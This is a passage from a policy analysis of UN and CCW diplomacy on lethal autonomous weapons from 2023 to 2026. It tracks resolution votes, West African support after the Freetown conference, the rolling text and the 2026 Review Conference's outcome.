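Sierra Leone was again the only African state among the original sponsors when the third draft appeared on 14 October 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 original sponsors and ten that joined later, including Cabo Verde. The UN library's entry for the adopted resolution, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives a different set of additional sponsors, among them China, Eritrea and Russia. This is almost certainly a cataloguing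 error, because the entry takes those names from the record of the 51st plenary meeting, but the Assembly adopted the resolution at the 52nd. Russia had also voted against both earlier resolutions.

The draft called on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", "with a view to future negotiation". It relied on the CCW talks in Geneva even more than the 2024 resolution had. It encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying where or how, rather than providing for another round of consultations in New York. The reference to the Secretary-General's appeals also changed, from calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations to calls to "commence" them. This change was realistic, because his 2026 deadline was approaching and negotiations had not started. The First Committee passed the draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.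 The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

In October 2026 the First Committee passed the fourth text, draft L.37, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, describes it in allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as a call for the CCW's parties to negotiate additional rules on the use of autonomous weapons. Of the four texts, it comes closest to the first Freetown commitment. However, it leaves the negotiations to the CCW, where one objection can stop them, and states still disagreed about whether new rules should be legally binding. The CCW's Review Conference a month later did not settle that question, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

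Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against L.37. The 2024 concessions had evidently not secured lasting American support. Most African states voted in favour, but Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained, and Burundi had voted against the 2025 resolution. Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone were the African sponsors. Nigeria was a valuable addition, but it had co-sponsored the draft CCW protocol in 2022, so its support for a treaty predated Freetown.

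L.37 was still a draft when Hassen wrote on 20 November 2026. The Assembly adopted each of the three earlier resolutions in December, but it is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on L.37 yet.

### Counting the West African votes

In the full Assembly vote of December 2023, 8 of the 15 states that belonged to ECOWAS at the time of the Freetown conference supported the resolution. In December 2024, 14 did, and all 15 appear to have voted for it in December 2025. On these figures, support nearly doubled in the year of the conference, but the First Committee's vote of November 2023 suggests a different trend.

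| Members of ECOWAS in April 2024 | First Committee, Nov 2023 | Full Assembly, Dec 2023 | Full Assembly, Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal, Togo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Sierra Leone | Yes | No vote | Yes |
| The Gambia | No vote | Yes | Yes |
| Mali | Against | Against | Yes |
| Niger | Against | Abstained | Yes |
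| Benin | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| **Total voting yes** | **11** | **8** | **14** |

Eleven of the fifteen states had voted yes in committee more than five months before the Freetown conference, and The Gambia later told the Secretariat that it had meant to do the same. Four of the six votes gained between December 2023 and December 2024 came from Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had supported the first resolution in committee but then cast no vote in the full Assembly. The conference did not need to persuade these four, and their added votes reflect better attendance.

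Only Mali and Niger changed their positions. In December 2023 Mali voted exactly as Russia did, both on the resolution and on all eleven paragraphs that were voted on separately. A year later Mali voted yes, while Russia again voted no. The Freetown conference could have contributed, but both countries were already leaving ECOWAS, and it is unclear whether either attended. The new wording is another possible explanation. The sponsors had tied the New York consultations to the Group's mandate, which partly answered Russia's 2023 complaint and was perhaps enough for Mali and Niger.

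As a rough comparison, 31 of the 39 African states outside ECOWAS voted yes in 2023 and 37 did in 2024. They also gained six votes, though from a higher starting point, and five of the six came from states that had not voted in 2023.

Yes votes in the full Assembly rose from 152 to 166, and Human Rights Watch described state support as "growing". But the number of members that did not vote fell from 26 to 9 over the same period. In the First Committee, yes votes fell from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, then recovered to 163 in 2026. By that measure, support has been roughly flat since before the Freetown conference.

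These votes are also a poor test of commitment to the communiqué, because a government could vote for resolution 79/62 while opposing treaty negotiations, as the United States did. Sponsorship is a somewhat better test. Sierra Leone sponsored the resolutions every year from 2023 to 2026. The only other ECOWAS sponsors were Cabo Verde in 2023 and 2025 and Nigeria in 2026.

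## Work through African groupings and the Geneva talks since Freetown

Speaking for the African Union at Freetown, Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, director of its conflict management directorate, urged West African states to go well beyond a communiqué and bring lethal autonomous weapons into "the ECOWAS Convention". According to the African Union text of the speech, *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah* (Bah, 2024), Bah also called for a "comprehensive continental position" and wanted Sierra Leone to use its seats on the UN Security Council and the African Union's Peace and Security Council to champion new rules.

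African states have advanced their position furthest at the continental level. In 2026 the African parties to the CCW called for treaty negotiations in Geneva based on a draft text that Sierra Leone had already endorsed. That November, however, the CCW's Review Conference agreed only to two more years of expert work on an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

### The ECOWAS convention and the two councils

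Bah presumably meant the 2006 ECOWAS convention on small arms and light weapons, which bans transfers of such weapons into the region unless a government obtains an exemption, for instance for national defence. Adding autonomous weapons to it would have restricted what West African armies can buy, which none of the Freetown commitments does, and would not have needed Russian or American consent. But the convention covers weapons that one person or a small crew can carry, so governments would have had to widen it considerably to include most armed drones. Several of those governments were buying drones to fight insurgents.

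It is unclear whether ECOWAS has considered the proposal since the conference. In October 2025 Sierra Leone was still stressing the "urgency of developing" subregional standards for autonomous weapons, which suggests that the region had none.

Sierra Leone sat on the UN Security Council until the end of 2025, but how much it used the seat to raise autonomous weapons or military AI is also unclear. Fawundu (2025), a senior foreign ministry official, described some of the country's Council work in a speech to the First Committee, and all the work described concerned small arms. Sierra Leone had convened an informal meeting in April 2025 on weapons management under UN sanctions, and planned a high-level debate for its month as Council president that November. Small arms were a reasonable priority for a country whose war was fought with them.

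In 2025 the African Union's Peace and Security Council asked for a common African position and an African charter on AI, according to Hassen's analysis in allAfrica. The council also called for governance frameworks that comply with humanitarian law and establish meaningful human control. Sierra Leone's part in these decisions is unknown. The decisions are requests for further work. A position on AI would not necessarily settle the position on autonomous weapons that Bah had recommended, because some autonomous weapons, such as older defensive guns, don't rely on modern AI.

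### Speaking as chair of ECOWAS

Fawundu gave the First Committee speech on 9 October 2025, a few months after Bio became chair of ECOWAS's Authority of Heads of State and Government. Fawundu said that Sierra Leone, "As Chair of ECOWAS", stressed the importance of the "Path Towards the Negotiation Process of a Legally Binding Instrument", which Fawundu attributed to resolution 78/241.

In resolution 78/241 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, as Fawundu acknowledged in the same sentence, but it did not adopt any such path. The phrase comes from the Freetown conference, whose theme Politico SL gives as an ECOWAS perspective on "a Path towards the Negotiation Process". The speech probably merged the conference's theme with the resolution. The passage was also out of date, because the Secretary-General had published the report 14 months earlier and Sierra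 Leone's foreign minister had since spoken at the New York consultations on it. Fawundu did not mention either event, the Freetown communiqué, or the Geneva draft that Sierra Leone had endorsed a month before.

The speech does not show that other ECOWAS members agreed with it, because Fawundu introduced it as remarks in a "national capacity" and mentioned the chair only in the passage on resolution 78/241. The chairmanship gave Sierra Leone a good opportunity to ask the Authority to endorse the Freetown communiqué, but it is not known whether it did.

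Fawundu was more specific than the communiqué in calling for subregional standards on the "procurement, transfer, and deployment" of autonomous weapons. They would apply to West African armies' own conduct, and ECOWAS could adopt them without waiting for the Geneva talks.

### The rolling text

The Group of Governmental Experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that diplomats call the rolling text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, assembled the first version from states' proposals and revised it as the talks went on. The CCW's parties had told the Group in 2023 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore end up in a protocol, a political declaration or no instrument at all.

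By June 2026 the text described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It followed the two-tier approach, required human judgement and control, and included measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability.

Sierra Leone endorsed the text by name before the African Group did, when it joined a statement that Brazil delivered. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists Sierra Leone among 39 parties that considered the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and were ready to begin them within the CCW. Lesotho and Malawi were the only other African states on the list. Brazil read an updated statement on 31 August 2026, the first day of the Group's final session, and again named Sierra Leone, according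 to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Nigeria associated itself with the updated statement as an observer.

The African Group's parties to the CCW followed in March 2026. By 4 September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the text. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members. The organisation, which monitors state positions for Stop Killer Robots, also counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, up from the 119 that the Future of Life Institute had found two years earlier. Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a binding instrument.

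The count of 76 probably overstates how firmly African governments agree. Twenty-six states endorsed the text for the first time in March 2026, and the African Group's statement must account for many of them. Burundi had voted against the General Assembly's resolution three months earlier, but the group presumably spoke for it too, because it is a CCW party. A group statement can include governments that have not thought much about the subject or did not want to object in public.

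African states were also less prominent in the detailed drafting. Automated Decision Research names 25 states that spoke at least five times at the March session, and none is African. This fits the staffing problems that Bhila's interviewees described.

### What the African Group wanted

Algeria spoke for the African parties on 31 August 2026. It called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations and asked the Review Conference to adopt a negotiating mandate. It said remaining differences should be settled in those negotiations rather than delay them. This was clearer than the Freetown communiqué, which had named neither a forum nor a draft.

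The group also wanted rules that would not constrain the "lawful development, acquisition and use" of technologies that states need for defence. This significant reservation could simply protect defensive systems and ordinary drones, but a government could also cite it against the kind of import controls that Bah had recommended. The group insisted on human judgement and control at every stage from a weapon's design to its use, and said that states cannot transfer responsibility to machines.

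Algeria did not ask for a ban on weapons that target people, though Sri Lanka and the Holy See both did that morning. Sri Lanka called the lack of one a gap in the text. Sierra Leone had sought such a ban in 2021, but it accepted a starting point without one when it endorsed the text as a basis for negotiations. It could still propose the ban once negotiations began. The compromise was probably sensible, because holding out for the ban at this stage would have risked losing the negotiations altogether.

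Sierra Leone spoke for the African Group on other weapons in 2026. It delivered the group's statements on cluster munitions in July (African Group, 2026) and at the Arms Trade Treaty conference in late August (African Group, 2026), days before Algeria spoke on autonomous weapons. Other African governments therefore trusted Sierra Leone's diplomats to represent them on disarmament. The public statements do not explain why Algeria represented the group in the autonomous weapons talks.

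Hassen, writing for the Institute for Security Studies on 20 November, argued that the Freetown communiqué "could not secure a clear negotiating mandate". This is a little unfair as a criticism of the conference, because West African representatives had no power to grant a mandate, though they could have committed their governments to demand one.

Hassen also argued that the African position might be less widely shared than hoped, pointing to the abstentions of Burundi and the Republic of Congo on draft L.37 in October. Two abstentions are weak evidence of division across a continent of more than 50 states, especially as Burundi had moved from opposition to abstention. Stronger evidence is that African governments agree on negotiating a treaty but not on much of what it should contain. South Africa, for instance, supported Algeria's statement and then proposed narrowing the definition to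 weapons that can "positively identify" a target. It hoped this would make identification more reliable, but under that definition a weapon that identifies its targets badly might fall outside the rules.

Hassen's practical proposals would not depend on a treaty. Under them, African governments would make suppliers disclose how a weapon selects targets and how it performed in tests, and would reassess the weapon after software changes. Fawundu had called for procurement standards of this sort.

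### The consensus report of September 2026

The Group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of the session. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed to the text. That is the CCW's entire membership, so in practice the figure means only that no party objected. The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

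Delegations reached consensus by giving up parts of the text that the 76 states had endorsed. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted the absence of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France listed several subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Sierra Leone did not block the final version, but its endorsement of the earlier text does not show that it was satisfied with the result.

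The parties also disagreed about what to do next. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted to move to negotiations. Russia wanted the Group to remain "a forum for discussions". It considers existing law sufficient, and it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions. It also thought each state should choose its own methods of human control.

The United States took a softer line, praising the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgement but saying that the Group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. It suggested a mandate of several years, with more meetings and technical subgroups. Some of this work was necessary, given the gaps that France listed, but negotiators could have done it while drafting a protocol. After more than a decade of talks, it is hard to tell whether a state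 that asks for more time is trying to delay the process.

South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against taking the subject outside the CCW. If other African governments agree, they will have limited leverage over Russia and the United States. Both can veto a decision in the CCW, and the main pressure other states can apply is the threat to negotiate elsewhere.

Supporters made a last public appeal on 23 September at a ministerial forum at Nigeria House in New York. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the government sponsors as Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. Sierra Leone, which had helped to organise the 2025 reception in the same building, was not on the list. That is weak evidence about its commitment, since a government can support an event without sponsoring it, and Sierra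 Leone co-sponsored L.37 the following month.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and immediately ran into a procedural dispute. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. The parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. Russia had used a procedural objection to similar effect in March 2022.

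Support for a treaty was nonetheless broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had called the conference an "inflection point" for turning shared understandings into action and wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

After talks that ran through the final night, the parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. According to Rauf, they avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. CNA likewise attributed the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

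The choice of verb probably matters less than the lack of any reference to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a treaty. But the CCW's parties specified only an instrument, which could turn out to be a political declaration, and they have not agreed that it will ban or restrict any weapon.

The Group's earlier mandates covered only possible measures and elements. The parties have now asked for the instrument itself, and the experts start with an agreed definition. This gives treaty supporters something to build on, so calling the outcome a dead end, as Deen does, goes slightly too far. But any party can still stop the work or insist that the result be voluntary.

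Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Rauf expects the states most committed to a treaty to become more willing to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. They would be following the example of the Oslo Process, the separate negotiations that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Whether they leave will depend largely on what the experts achieve by the end of 2028.

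It is unclear whether Sierra Leone spoke at the conference in its own name or again relied on a group. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Kazakhstan read a statement for Sierra Leone and 12 other states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*.
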